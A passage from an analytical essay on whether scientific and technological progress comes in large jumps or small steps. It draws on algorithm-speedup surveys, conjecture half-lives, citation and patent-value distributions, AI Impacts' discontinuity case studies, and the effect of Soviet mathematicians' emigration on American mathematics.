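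Grace also reproduces quite different figures, which the SAT researcher João Marques-Silva selected in hindsight. One problem took a 1994 solver 311 seconds and a 1996 solver, Grasp, 0.02 seconds, a speedup of more than 15,000 times in two years. A 2003 solver was no faster on the same problem. Grasp, which Marques-Silva helped write, identified the cause of each dead end in its search and added it as a new constraint, which let it skip many similar dead ends. A single program built around a strong idea can therefore produce an enormous jump on a suitable problem. But Marques-Silva chose these examples to illustrate fast progress, and it's unclear what hardware he used.

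*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020) separated the effects of software and hardware more directly, by comparing twenty-year-old solvers on new computers with modern solvers on twenty-year-old computers. It found that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

These results don't show how much additional researchers would have contributed. Grace wanted to know how much improvement a year of an intelligent person's time produces, but found information on effort much harder to get than information on results. The number of people working on a problem probably changes little over a few years, so a jump in one of her otherwise smooth curves likely has a cause other than a larger workforce.

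In the larger survey, *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Sherry and Thompson drew on 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers from eleven areas of computer science. They sorted algorithms into 113 families, each made up of algorithms that solve the same problem. Comparison sorting, for example, is a family of 18 algorithms. They considered only exact methods that guarantee a correct answer, and counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the rate at which worst-case running time grows with problem size. By this definition, families averaged only 1.44 improvements after their first algorithm.

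Just under half of the algorithm families showed little or no gain even on large problems, while 14% improved by an average of more than 1,000% a year. In that 14%, the first algorithm took exponential time, meaning that each added item multiplied the work, and a later one took polynomial time. For a problem with 100 items, an exponential algorithm might take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, too many for any plausible advance in hardware to make feasible, while a cubic one would take a million.

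As with the Fourier transform, the gains grew with the size of the problem.

| Problem size | Median improvement a year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Sherry and Thompson point out that hardware improved smoothly while algorithms improved in large, infrequent jumps. One of their examples is the maximum-subarray problem, which is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list with the largest sum. In 1977 Ulf Grenander proposed a brute-force method that takes about n³ steps. He soon reduced this to n², Michael Shamos reduced it to n log n, and in 1982 Joseph Kadane reduced it to n. For a list of a million numbers, those three insights cut the number of steps by factors of about one million, 50,000 and 20. No further jump of this kind is possible, because any correct method has to read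 the whole list.

Methods for building optimal binary search trees, which let a program look things up quickly, improved even faster. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth published one that takes polynomial time, and Hu and Tucker published a much faster one the same year. According to Sherry and Thompson, no exact method since then has had a running time that grows more slowly with the size of the problem than Hu and Tucker's.

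Grace describes smooth progress and Sherry and Thompson describe steps, but much of the difference comes from what they measured. Sherry and Thompson's data exclude changes that double an algorithm's speed without changing its growth rate. With small improvements removed, the remaining ones are bound to look large and rare. Grace's and Bixby's curves average many problems and many kinds of improvement, which hides steps that affect only a few problems. Progress tends to be lumpier when the task is defined more narrowly. One insight can account for nearly all the progress there will ever be on a single well-defined problem, while a field made up of hundreds of such problems may advance quite evenly.

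The algorithm families that Sherry and Thompson classed as having no gain are also a mixed group. Some had already reached the best possible growth rate, which no number of extra researchers could lower. Others may have had little attention, so extra researchers might have helped a great deal. In still others, the algorithms improved, but only from one exponential running time to a smaller one. Sherry and Thompson counted this as no effective gain because the problem stayed too large for any computer.

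Progress has also slowed since the 1970s, when researchers founded 23 new algorithm families and improved 34% of those already known, with both rates falling in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms had become optimal, that the easy improvements had already been made, or that researchers had moved to approximate methods. These explanations have different implications for a larger pool of researchers, but the data can't distinguish between them.

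### How long conjectures stay open

Pure mathematics has no running times to compare, so AI Impacts looked at how long problems stay unsolved. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, written for the group, reports on a list of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates they were posed and, where applicable, settled. The group compiled the list in 2014 and updated it in 2020.

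Many of the conjectures are still open, and leaving them out would make problems look easier than they are. The group therefore used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients in a trial are still alive. For each age at which somebody settled a conjecture, the method divides the number settled by the number that were still open just before. If 40 conjectures were still open after 80 years and mathematicians then settled one, the estimated share still open would fall by one-fortieth. That calculation excludes conjectures younger than 80 years.

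The resulting curve closely follows an exponential with a half-life of 117 years. An open conjecture therefore has about a 0.6% chance of being resolved in any given year, however long it has been open. About a quarter would be resolved within 50 years and 45% within a century.

Bergal warns of several biases. People may remember old conjectures more readily if somebody solved them, which would make the half-life look too short. Especially hard conjectures may be more famous, which would make the half-life look too long for conjectures in general. Very recent solutions are probably over-represented. Data points are also scarce at the longest ages, and the fit omits the final one, at 750 years.

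A list of problems fixed in advance avoids the bias of remembering only the successes. David Hilbert published 23 problems in 1900. METR divides them into 28 parts and counts twelve as resolved, seven as open and nine as disputed, partly solved or too vague to judge. Assuming a constant yearly chance of resolution, the half-life would be 155 years if those nine count as open and 87 years if they are excluded. Bergal's figure falls between the two. The mathematician Ben Green has circulated a list of 100 problems, mostly in number theory and combinatorics, since 2018. Mathematicians resolved 13 of the 101 entries that METR scored from 2019 to 2025, which implies a half-life of about 35 years. Green's is a working list in his own fields, so its problems may simply be closer to a solution than Hilbert's were.

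All these figures measure timing. They count a proof as one event whether it opened a new branch of mathematics or settled a curiosity, and however many insights it took. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s relied on a link that Gerhard Frey, Jean-Pierre Serre and Ken Ribet had established in the 1980s between the theorem and a quite different conjecture. The conjecture data would record all of this work as a single date.

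An exponential curve is weak evidence that proofs come from single insights. Waiting times would follow such a curve if each conjecture needed one insight that was equally likely to arrive in any year. If a proof needed ten insights in sequence, very few conjectures would be proved in the early years. But a mixture of easy and hard conjectures has the opposite effect, because the easy ones are proved first and the ones left are harder. The two effects could roughly cancel, so proofs that need several insights could also produce a roughly exponential curve.

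The constant rate is more puzzling because the number of mathematicians has grown. Suppose the profession grew by 2% a year and each conjecture's chance of being settled grew in proportion. A conjecture would then be seven times as likely to be settled in its hundredth year as in its first, and the curve would fall further and further below an exponential. Bergal's data show no clear sign of this.

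Mathematicians may pose new conjectures in proportion to their numbers, so that each conjecture gets no more attention than before. Ten times as many mathematicians would then settle ten times as many conjectures a year, and the half-life would not change. Or extra attention may help, but the conjectures still open when it arrives may be the harder ones. Most conjectures may also need tools from elsewhere in mathematics, in which case extra people working on a conjecture directly would hardly help settle it sooner. The biases in the list could also hide a real trend.

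These explanations lead to very different forecasts for a sudden increase in the research pool. If 1,000 open conjectures have a half-life of 117 years, mathematicians settle about six a year. If a thousand times as many mathematicians worked on them, and each conjecture's chance of being settled rose in proportion, the half-life would shrink to 43 days and only about three conjectures would be left after a year. This would be a large level jump made up of ordinary proofs. But if the proofs depend on tools that have to be developed one after another, the same increase might settle only a few conjectures early. The conjecture data alone cannot show which case is right, because they do not include how many people worked on each problem.

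### Why the measured sizes are uncertain

The growth rate that theorists study ignores constant factors, but this is usually harmless. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the actual number of steps for the first and last algorithms in 65% of their families, and wherever they could compare the two measures, the gains were nearly identical. Some of the most famous results are exceptions. As far as they know, nobody has ever implemented the 1990 matrix-multiplication algorithm or its successors, because their large constants make them impractical. The fall in the exponent from 2.3755 to 2.371339 has saved no running time in practice, and Khachiyan's ellipsoid method has saved hardly any. Theorists still rank Khachiyan's result among the most important in the field because of what it showed about other problems.

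The choice of metric can also change the apparent shape of progress. Grace notes that progress that is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by some other. The largest number that anyone had factored grew steadily for two decades, by about 5.5 digits a year. Much of that growth may have come from more computing time, since the amount used to set the records had risen about ten-thousandfold since 1990. Koch and colleagues point out that if testers of solvers count the time limit as the old software's time on problems it can't solve, they can get any speedup they like by raising the limit and adding more such problems. In one earlier comparison of CPLEX versions, the average speedup was about 12-fold overall but 528-fold on problems that had taken the older version more than 27 hours.

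Rediscovery makes it hard to date an insight. Cooley and Tukey made the fast Fourier transform famous, but Carl Friedrich Gauss had worked out a form of it around 1805 while calculating the orbits of asteroids. His work on it was published only after his death, and almost nobody noticed it. I. J. Good also published closely related methods before Cooley and Tukey, in 1958.

Gauss's version is usually cited as an example of a lost insight, but it also saved little work in his own time. Transforming twelve measurements directly takes 144 multiplications. Splitting them into three groups of four takes about 84, which is a useful but modest saving for someone calculating by hand. The insight became enormously important because electronic computers and large data sets arrived. A hundred more mathematicians of Gauss's ability in 1805 might have found the method several times over, but the measured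 jump would still have come in the 1960s.

Survivorship bias affects which histories people study. In 2010 a council advising the US president wrote that in many areas, gains from algorithms had vastly exceeded gains from faster processors. Sherry and Thompson object that the council's data came only from linear solvers. Because of this bias, Grace recommends trusting competitions over retrospective accounts, and problems chosen early over those chosen after some progress.

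Lists of famous results are also biased because they include most of the largest insights and almost none of the small ones. Suppose the sizes of a field's insights follow a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1.5, and historians remember only the largest 1%. The remembered insights would account for about 22% of the field's total progress. Calculating the largest insight's share from the remembered ones alone would therefore overestimate it almost fivefold, even if every size on the list were measured correctly.

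## How uneven is progress in science and technology as a whole?

Citation databases cover obscure papers as well as famous ones, whereas histories of algorithms favour famous results. In 2018 Hanson proposed using citations to test whether some fields are lumpier than others, meaning that more of their progress comes from a few large insights. Larger advances usually gain more citations, he reasoned, so in a lumpier field a few papers should hold an unusually large share of the citations. But citation distributions have nearly the same shape in every field, once researchers adjust for some fields citing more than others. Hanson concluded that no field is likely to be much lumpier than the rest.

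He was replying to Yudkowsky, who had cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence that AI advances in large steps. The program became extremely strong at the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Hanson answered that one large advance, like one large earthquake, shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how large such events usually are. He said two in a row would be stronger evidence, as would unusually concentrated citations in recent machine-learning research, which anyone could check with existing data.

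### One curve for many fields

The main evidence for a common shape comes from *Universality of citation distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008), which studied papers from 1999 in 14 fields, ranging from mathematics to tropical medicine. By raw count, a paper with 100 citations was about 50 times as common in developmental biology as in aerospace engineering. But dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year made the 14 curves nearly coincide. A lognormal distribution with a variance of 1.3 in the logarithms fitted them well. In haematology, neuroimaging and nuclear physics, papers from 1990 and 2004 followed the same curve.

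Their data also include the most-cited paper in each field, so one can calculate its share of the total. The averages exclude uncited papers.

| Field (papers from 1999) | Papers | Average citations | Most-cited paper | Its share of all citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8,440 | 6.0 | 191 | 0.4% |
| Microbiology | 9,761 | 21.5 | 803 | 0.4% |
| Developmental biology | 2,982 | 38.7 | 520 | 0.5% |
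| Astronomy and astrophysics | 7,399 | 23.8 | 1,028 | 0.6% |
| Nuclear physics | 3,965 | 10.9 | 434 | 1.0% |
| Aerospace engineering | 1,070 | 5.7 | 95 | 1.6% |

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson said that the few most-cited papers make up a relatively small fraction of all citations. This is true of single papers, but much less true of the top tenth. If citations follow the fitted lognormal, the most-cited 10% of papers receive about 44% of the citations, the top 1% receive 12%, and the bottom half receive 13%. Measured by citations, a field's progress depends heavily on a minority of its papers, but in a field the size of mathematics that minority contains more than 800 papers a year.

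Citation counts also have a ceiling, because a later paper can add only one citation to an earlier one. The mathematics papers of 1999 collected about 50,000 citations altogether, so by this measure the most-cited one was worth less than a day and a half of the field's output. A paper worth ten years of output would need about 500,000 citations. But if mathematicians went on publishing 8,440 papers a year and every one cited the same discovery, it would have only 84,400 after a decade. These data therefore could not show that a discovery had moved mathematics forward by decades.

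### How much the fields differ

Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, repeated the test with about 750,000 papers in 184 fields, including the social sciences. Overall, 10% of papers had more than 2.36 times the average number of citations for their field. In 55 fields, the share of papers above that line was below 9% or above 11%, ranging from 7% in crystallography to 14% in paper and wood science. If every field had the same citation distribution, chance would put only about 13 fields outside the 9% to 11% range. Fields that stood out in 1999 also tended to stand out in 1994, so chance explains only part of the differences.

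Much of the disagreement with the earlier study comes from papers that nobody cited. About two-thirds of the papers in petroleum and aerospace engineering were still uncited after ten years, while almost every paper in the behavioural sciences had been cited. When Waltman and colleagues left out uncited papers, as Radicchi and colleagues had done, only 23 of 176 fields fell outside the range, compared with an expected 14.

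Counting the papers above a threshold is also a poor way to detect a field in which one paper receives most of the citations. Suppose a field has 100 papers, one with 901 citations and the others with one each. The average is 10, and only 1% of the papers exceed 2.36 times the average. By this test the field looks less top-heavy than crystallography, although a single paper has 90% of its citations.

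Because a single curve doesn't fit every field, Radicchi and Castellano (2012), in *A reverse engineering approach to the suppression of citation biases*, measured how citation distributions differ between fields. They used about three million papers in 172 fields and matched them by rank, so that a paper at the edge of the top 1% in agronomy corresponds to one at the edge of the top 1% in science as a whole. In nearly every field, a paper's citations were proportional to a power of its counterpart's citations. The power was usually around 0.85, but it was 0.77 in agronomy and 1.19 in software engineering. A tenfold difference in citations between two papers in science as a whole therefore corresponds to about a sixfold difference in agronomy and a fifteenfold difference in software engineering. These powers were fairly stable over almost 30 years. According to the review *Science of science*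 (2022), this adjustment makes the distributions highly similar across nearly all fields.

Hanson's argument therefore holds in a weaker form. The citation curves belong to one family, but some fields are persistently more uneven than others. If the curves are lognormal and a typical field has the variance that Radicchi and colleagues found in 2008, the top tenth of papers would receive roughly 40% of the citations in agronomy and 62% in software engineering. At least one branch of computing is therefore on the more uneven side, though its progress is far from depending on a single paper.

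### Whether citations measure size

The shared curve may reflect how people cite rather than how large discoveries are. A paper that already has many citations is easier to find and so tends to attract more. Radicchi and colleagues mention that votes for candidates in proportional elections follow a very similar curve, with a variance of about 1.1. *Science of science* reports that citations of whole institutions (variance 1.7) and journals (1.4) do too. If popularity spreads in much the same way whatever people are choosing, a shared curve is weak evidence that progress is equally uneven in all fields.

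In a note added to his argument, Hanson raised the related possibility that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. The best paper of the year would then collect about the same multiple of the average whether it was slightly better than the runner-up or a thousand times better, and every field would have the same citation curve, however lumpy its progress. Hanson thought this unlikely and wanted clear evidence that lumpiness varies greatly between fields before accepting it. The ceiling on citations gives the idea some support, at least for the very largest discoveries.

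Another difficulty is that all fields could be equally lumpy. If the sizes of advances followed a power law with a small tail exponent, a few very large advances would dominate every field, and no field would stand out in a comparison. Hanson's comparison can therefore show only that a field is no lumpier than others. To show that progress consists mostly of modest steps, he also needs evidence of how concentrated it is in the largest advances. The measured concentration of citations does support him. With a lognormal variance of 1.3, the yearly citation total in a field of 8,440 papers would typically vary by only about 2%.

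Some readers objected that companies and armed forces keep important work secret, so citations could miss the largest advances. Hanson replied that people who call recent progress in machine learning lumpy point to published results, so published results are a fair test of their claim. This is a good answer to those people, but it doesn't settle the objection for technology in general, where a firm may never publish its best process and a citation count in 1945 would have missed the atomic bomb.

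None of this depends on when AI will arrive, so Hanson could be right about lumpiness even if his forecast is badly wrong. He told AI Impacts in an interview that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, but he based that on how much work seemed to remain, judging partly from what experienced AI researchers said. Lumpiness affects only how far the actual date could be from such an estimate. If AI needed one giant insight with an average wait of two centuries, it would have a half-percent chance of arriving in any given year, whereas if it needed thousands of small insights with the same average total wait, it would probably arrive close to the two-century mark.

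### What inventions are worth

Hanson suggested that data on patent value might be more directly relevant than paper citations. Such data show much greater inequality. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, compared eight data sets on inventions and innovations from companies and universities. The top 10% captured 48% to 93% of the returns, so even the most equal of the eight was slightly more concentrated than the fitted curve for scientific citations.

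National figures run from just below this range to about its middle. *Apportioning value in patent portfolio license and sale agreements* reports estimates that the economist Ariel Pakes published in 1986.

| Country | Share of value in top 10% of patents | Share of value in bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|
| France | 69% | 1.8% |
| United Kingdom | 56% | 3.3% |
| Germany | 47% | 7.3% |

A patent office that accepts more trivial applications will have a larger share of nearly worthless patents, so these differences need not mean that French inventors made more uneven progress than German ones.

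*The size distribution of innovations revisited* (Silverberg and Verspagen, 2007) estimated tail exponents for patent citations and financial returns. The data included European and American patent citations, patent holders' survey estimates of what their patents were worth, and Harvard University's licence income. A lognormal described the distributions fairly well overall, but the far tails were fatter than a lognormal's. The tail exponent was between 3 and 5 for patent citations and between about 0.6 and 1 for financial returns.

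This difference greatly affects what a larger research pool would do. At 3 to 5, the most valuable patent's share of total value shrinks quickly as the number of patents grows, but below 1 it doesn't shrink toward zero. At 0.6, all the other patents together would be worth only about one and a half times as much as the most valuable one, however many there were.

The two ranges also suggest how far citations can understate differences in value. If more valuable patents always have more citations, and the tail exponent is 4 for citations and 0.8 for value, then value grows as the fifth power of citations, so a patent with twice the citations is worth 32 times as much. This is close to what Hanson had thought unlikely, that enormous differences in size would produce only modest differences in citations. Similar citation curves could therefore hide differences in lumpiness between fields, though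 this example doesn't show that such differences exist.

The financial exponents are uncertain and may be a poor measure of the size of insights. Economists disagree about whether the far tail of patent values follows a power law or a lognormal, and it is hard to tell because any sample contains few very valuable patents. A patent's value also depends on much more than the size of the insight. A small improvement to a drug that millions of people take can earn more than a deep idea with no immediate buyers. Patent holders also cannot charge for every benefit of their work, so some of the largest insights may have earned little.

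Still, Scherer and Harhoff found returns so skewed that even someone who backs a large number of projects cannot average away much of the variation. If their data are a good guide, the financial returns from a much larger pool of inventors could continue to vary widely from year to year.

### Sudden jumps in performance

A valuable patent may cover one small step in a steady trend, so differences in patent value don't by themselves show that technology advances in jumps. AI Impacts looked for jumps in performance records, such as the speed of aircraft or the length of bridges. It first collected around ninety suggestions of possible discontinuities, some by offering a bounty. It then completed 21 case studies covering 38 trends, and measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equalled.

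Ten events produced robust jumps equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Another 53 produced smaller or less robust jumps. Five of these were clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years, while in the other 48 cases the earlier trend was too short, noisy or irregular for the jump to be remarkable. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each of the ten large events. One was the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Until 1919 the fastest way to cross was by ship. That year Alcock and Brown flew across in about 16 hours, about four times as fast as the record liner. AI Impacts counts the flight as a 351-year discontinuity in how fast a military payload could cross the ocean.

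But aeroplanes had been improving step by step. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, which record-holding liners were averaging by about 1909, but it couldn't fly far enough to compete with them. When planes had the range, sixteen years of gradual gains in speed showed up in the Atlantic record all at once. Intercontinental missiles later caused another jump in crossing speed. A missile without power for most of its flight has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so the first one to do it was bound to be much faster than any bomber.

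More aircraft engineers would have improved both the speed and range of planes sooner. The first plane with enough range would probably still have flown at about the same speed, so the jump would have come earlier without being much larger.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was an even larger jump, but only for short messages. Messages had taken more than a week by ship. For a message of 140 characters, AI Impacts measured a discontinuity of 2,085 years. But the cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable also stopped working after about a month.

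### What caused the largest jumps

New science played a part in some of the ten events. Nuclear weapons used a source of energy that physicists had only recently discovered, and the superconductor of 1987 belonged to a surprising class of materials found the year before. But Grace lists several other features of nuclear weapons that could help explain their jump. A bomb needs a critical mass of material, so a partial success is worth very little. By the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, the technology was worth building on a huge scale. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 prices, presumably far more than anyone had been spending on explosives research.

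Other jumps seem to have depended more on ambition than on discovery. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought building such a large ship was a good idea. It lost money for years. In the First World War, the German army's Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles high, when the previous record known to AI Impacts was around one mile. The shells were small, and the gun was only accurate enough to hit a city. Earlier armies may have been able to build such a gun but had no reason to want one.

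Jumps were most common in measures that were not the main point of the technology. The 16 trends that tracked a feature of some product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, including doubtful ones. The other 22 trends averaged 0.7. Grace asked whether trends jump less when more people are trying hard to improve them, but did not test this. If they do, a larger research pool might make jumps rarer in the measures that matter most.

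Famous inventions often produced no jump. Penicillin transformed the treatment of syphilis, but AI Impacts found no sudden drop in American cases or deaths equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The earlier drug worked about as well when patients took it, and penicillin's main advantage was that it was much less unpleasant. The image-recognition program AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the previous trend, which covered a very short period.

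Jumps tended to accompany lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in rate at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace describes this as a quick observation that someone should check. Still, the pattern makes it harder to treat a jump in level and an increase in rate as alternatives, since one may be an early sign of the other.

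### A less selective sample

AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to jump, so its 32% is at best a loose upper bound for technology in general. Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had probably not been thinking about jumps. After reading briefly about each one, he judged that 19 had had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big.

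| | AI Impacts | Sempere |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 38 trends, chosen as likely to jump | 50 technologies from a general list |
| Test | Years of earlier progress, plus a judgement of how clear the trend was | Personal judgement after brief reading |
| Share with any jump | 53% | 38% |
| Share with a major jump | 32% (large and robust) | 24% (big) |

The 24% is lower than AI Impacts' figure, but it is surprisingly high for a list not chosen for its jumps. Sempere's estimated yearly rate is higher than AI Impacts'. Excluding printing, technologies with a big jump took an average of 88 years to reach it, counting from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever came later. That is a chance of roughly 1% a year, compared with 0.2% for large, robust jumps in the AI Impacts trends that had at least one. Much of this gap comes from the starting date. When he counted from the first mention of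 each technology, the average wait was 1,055 years, or about 0.1% a year, because technologies such as printing and aviation have very long early histories in which little happened.

The rest of the disagreement is largely about what counts as a jump. Sempere guessed that a closer investigation would confirm only a third of his 12 big cases as large and robust, which would leave 4 of the 50, or 8%. A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts study compared the two lists. AI Impacts had investigated eight of Sempere's technologies, seven of which he had rated as plausibly big, and had found large, robust jumps in three. If three-sevenths of his 12 big cases passed the same test, about 10% of technologies would have had such a jump, though eight technologies are too few for a precise estimate.

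Printing shows why the two approaches give different answers. Sempere counted the printing press as a big discontinuity. AI Impacts found that book prices seemed to drop sharply after it, but that they had apparently dropped about as much not long before, when paper replaced parchment. With so little data, the group couldn't say that the second drop was unusual. The clearer effect on the number of books produced was faster growth, with the doubling time falling from 104 years to 43. Sempere thinks that requiring a clear earlier trend excludes many real jumps merely because nobody kept good records. But without such a trend, it is hard to separate the effects of the press from changes that were already under way.

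Even with good records, the estimated size of a jump can depend on the trend used for comparison. British warships grew at an accelerating rate until the 1860s. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an ordinary linear or exponential trend, but 11 or 13 years ahead of a curve that accelerates as the warships' sizes did.

The breadth of a category could also matter. Aviation contains many narrower technologies, and one of them might jump even if most do not. Sempere found big jumps in 24% of the broad categories on his list and 24% of the narrower ones. The two groups had only 12 big jumps between them, so this is weak evidence that breadth makes no difference.

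One reader of *A prior for technological discontinuities* objected that a historian with enough archives and hindsight can make almost anything look continuous, and that what matters is whether a change surprised other people. Sempere replied that engineers built several versions of radar during the Second World War, each somewhat better than the last. He still counted radar as a big discontinuity, because massive state funding for parallel projects had made progress so fast, and because German submarines became much less effective once the Allies deployed it.

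## What happened when a field suddenly gained or lost researchers?

Histories of discoveries rarely record how many people were looking for them, so they can't show what additional researchers would have contributed. The closest thing to a direct test is an event, such as a war or the fall of a government, that abruptly changes the number of researchers in a field for reasons unrelated to the state of the field. Economists compare fields that gained or lost researchers with similar fields that did not, and measure how the gap between them changed after the event.

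This method can show a large effect even when researchers have only moved between fields. If twenty chemists leave dyes for plastics because a brilliant immigrant works on plastics, plastics will gain relative to dyes, even though chemists as a whole may discover no more than before. Determining whether the overall rate of discovery rose also requires an estimate of total discoveries across the fields.

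### Soviet mathematicians in America

For most of the Soviet period, the country's mathematicians worked largely apart from the West. The authorities opened their letters and required them to get special permission to publish abroad. The two communities came to specialise in different areas. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States.

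Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, studied how the arrival of Soviet mathematicians in the United States affected the 29,392 mathematicians already active there. The newcomers were few, but they averaged 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with seven for the Americans. Their share of papers rose from almost nothing to about 12% in the ten fields where Soviet mathematics had been relatively strongest, but stayed below 4% in the ten where American mathematics had been relatively strongest.

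They also brought unfamiliar ideas. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Nicolai Reshetikhin, who had come from the Soviet Union, showed him a large body of Soviet work on such problems, and Diaconis expected that together they would solve his problem. If many problems were like this one, contact between the two communities could have produced a level jump, as mathematicians quickly answered many questions that neither side could answer alone.

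Borjas and Doran scored each American by how closely the fields of their earlier papers matched the Soviet mix. The comparison group was the Americans with little overlap. They faced few new rivals and probably had little to learn from Soviet work, since only 5% of the references in the ten most American fields were to papers in Soviet-dominated fields.

The Americans with the most to learn, those whose fields overlapped most with the Soviets', did worse. After 1992, an American whose mix of fields matched the Soviet mix perfectly published about 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose mix was unrelated to it, after adjusting for their earlier records. Over seventeen years, that comes to 2.2 papers, about a third of the average American's output. The typical loss was much smaller because hardly any Americans matched so closely. Even among the ten most prolific, the highest correlation with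 the Soviet mix was 0.63.

Highly cited papers did not become more common among these Americans. In the quarter whose fields correlated most with the Soviet mix, the expected number of papers in the top 10% by citations fell by about 18%, and the number in the top 5% fell by about 15%. The estimated fall for the top 1% was 11%, but the margin of error includes no change. Americans who wrote papers with the newcomers avoided the decline, though they didn't produce more highly cited papers than before. The newcomers' own highly cited papers made up for some of the decline, and possibly all of it. Even the top 1% of a year's mathematics papers includes dozens, so a paper can reach it with a result far smaller than a leap.

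To find the effect on the total, Borjas and Doran predicted what the existing mathematicians would have published without the influx. For the 1990s, they extended the career patterns they saw before 1992. For the period up to 2008, they used data from the whole period and removed the estimated effect of overlap with Soviet research.

| Yearly totals | Papers, 1992–1999 | Papers, 1992–2008 | Citations, 1992–2008 |
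|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted without the influx | 9,482 | 7,548 | 38,194 |
| Existing American mathematicians | 8,875 | 7,399 | 36,667 |
| Soviet newcomers | 371 | 432 | 2,945 |
| Actual total | 9,246 | 7,831 | 39,612 |
| Difference from prediction | −236 | +284 | +1,418 |
| Standard error of the difference | 190 | 167 | 2,362 |

None of the three differences is statistically significant. Borjas and Doran conclude that the newcomers filled a gap left by the Americans, with no evidence of a large increase in the total number of papers. The figures for the 1990s support this, because they rule out a pure gain of 371 papers a year at the 95% confidence level. They also show no burst of papers like the one that might have occurred if many problems had suddenly become solvable.

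The figures up to 2008 are less clear. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 40 fewer papers a year to 610 more, a range that includes the newcomers' full 432. The second prediction would also miss any benefit that all American mathematicians shared equally, because it only compares those with more overlap to those with less.

### Why the total need not rise

Borjas and Doran think that American mathematics gained ideas from the influx but had little room for more mathematicians. Suppose a field has 100 posts, each holder writes two papers a year, and the journals print 200. Ten of the posts then go to immigrants who each write four papers a year. The 100 mathematicians now write 220 papers, but the journals still print 200. If editors accept all 40 papers by the immigrants, the original mathematicians' printed output falls from 200 to 160, though the average printed paper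 may be better.

The number of posts in American mathematics hardly changed. Departments that granted doctorates had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later. At the 82 highest-ranked institutions, the number fell from 3,740 to 3,613. Arthur Jaffe, who then chaired Harvard's mathematics department, and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help bring Soviet mathematicians into American departments, but all of them refused.

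Young mathematicians lost the most. For those with less than ten years' experience, working in exactly the same mix of fields as the Soviets roughly tripled the chance that they would stop publishing in any given year. Most of the estimates show no clear effect for mathematicians with more experience. Other mathematicians moved to less productive institutions, where they may have had more teaching and fewer contacts.

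Students with a Soviet adviser went on to publish 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students, but only about 3% of students had one. Students whose American advisers worked in Soviet-dominated fields published less after 1992 than such students had before. Borjas and Doran's rough estimate of the combined effect is slightly negative.

If a shortage of posts and journal space caused the losses, other countries' losses should depend on how many Soviet mathematicians they received and how much their own mathematicians relied on international journals. Borjas and Doran found both patterns. The two factors accounted for about 80% of the variation in losses among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, but only between 17% and 37% across all 26 countries in the study. Ten countries are very few for this calculation.

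Fixed journal space would also make paper counts a poor measure of discovery. If journals never printed more than 200 papers, a thousandfold increase in mathematicians would leave the count at 200, however much they discovered. Citations help somewhat, because better papers should attract more of them. Total citations were about 4% higher than predicted, well within the margin of error.

### Larger teams

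Soviet results could spread without anybody emigrating, because Western mathematicians could now read them and write to the people who had found them. *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2016) compared subfields of mathematics where Soviet researchers had been strong with subfields where they had been weak. Teams grew more in the Soviet-strong subfields, including outside the United States. According to the 2013 version of the study, *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, mathematicians in these subfields also cited earlier Soviet work more and became more specialised.

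Agrawal and colleagues suggest that when there is more to know, one person can master a smaller share of it, so specialists gain more by working together. The growth of teams is therefore not in itself evidence that researchers produced more results or larger ones. If a paper that one person used to write now needs two specialists, doubling the number of mathematicians may not double the number of papers.

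Borjas and Doran gave every author full credit for a joint paper, so a paper by three people counted three times. Larger teams in the fields where the Soviets were strong would therefore have raised the measured output of the Americans there. If Borjas and Doran had divided the credit among coauthors, the losses they found for those Americans would probably have been greater.

### The scientists Germany dismissed

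In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law that removed Jews from the civil service, including the universities. The affected departments lost colleagues for reasons unrelated to how their research was going.

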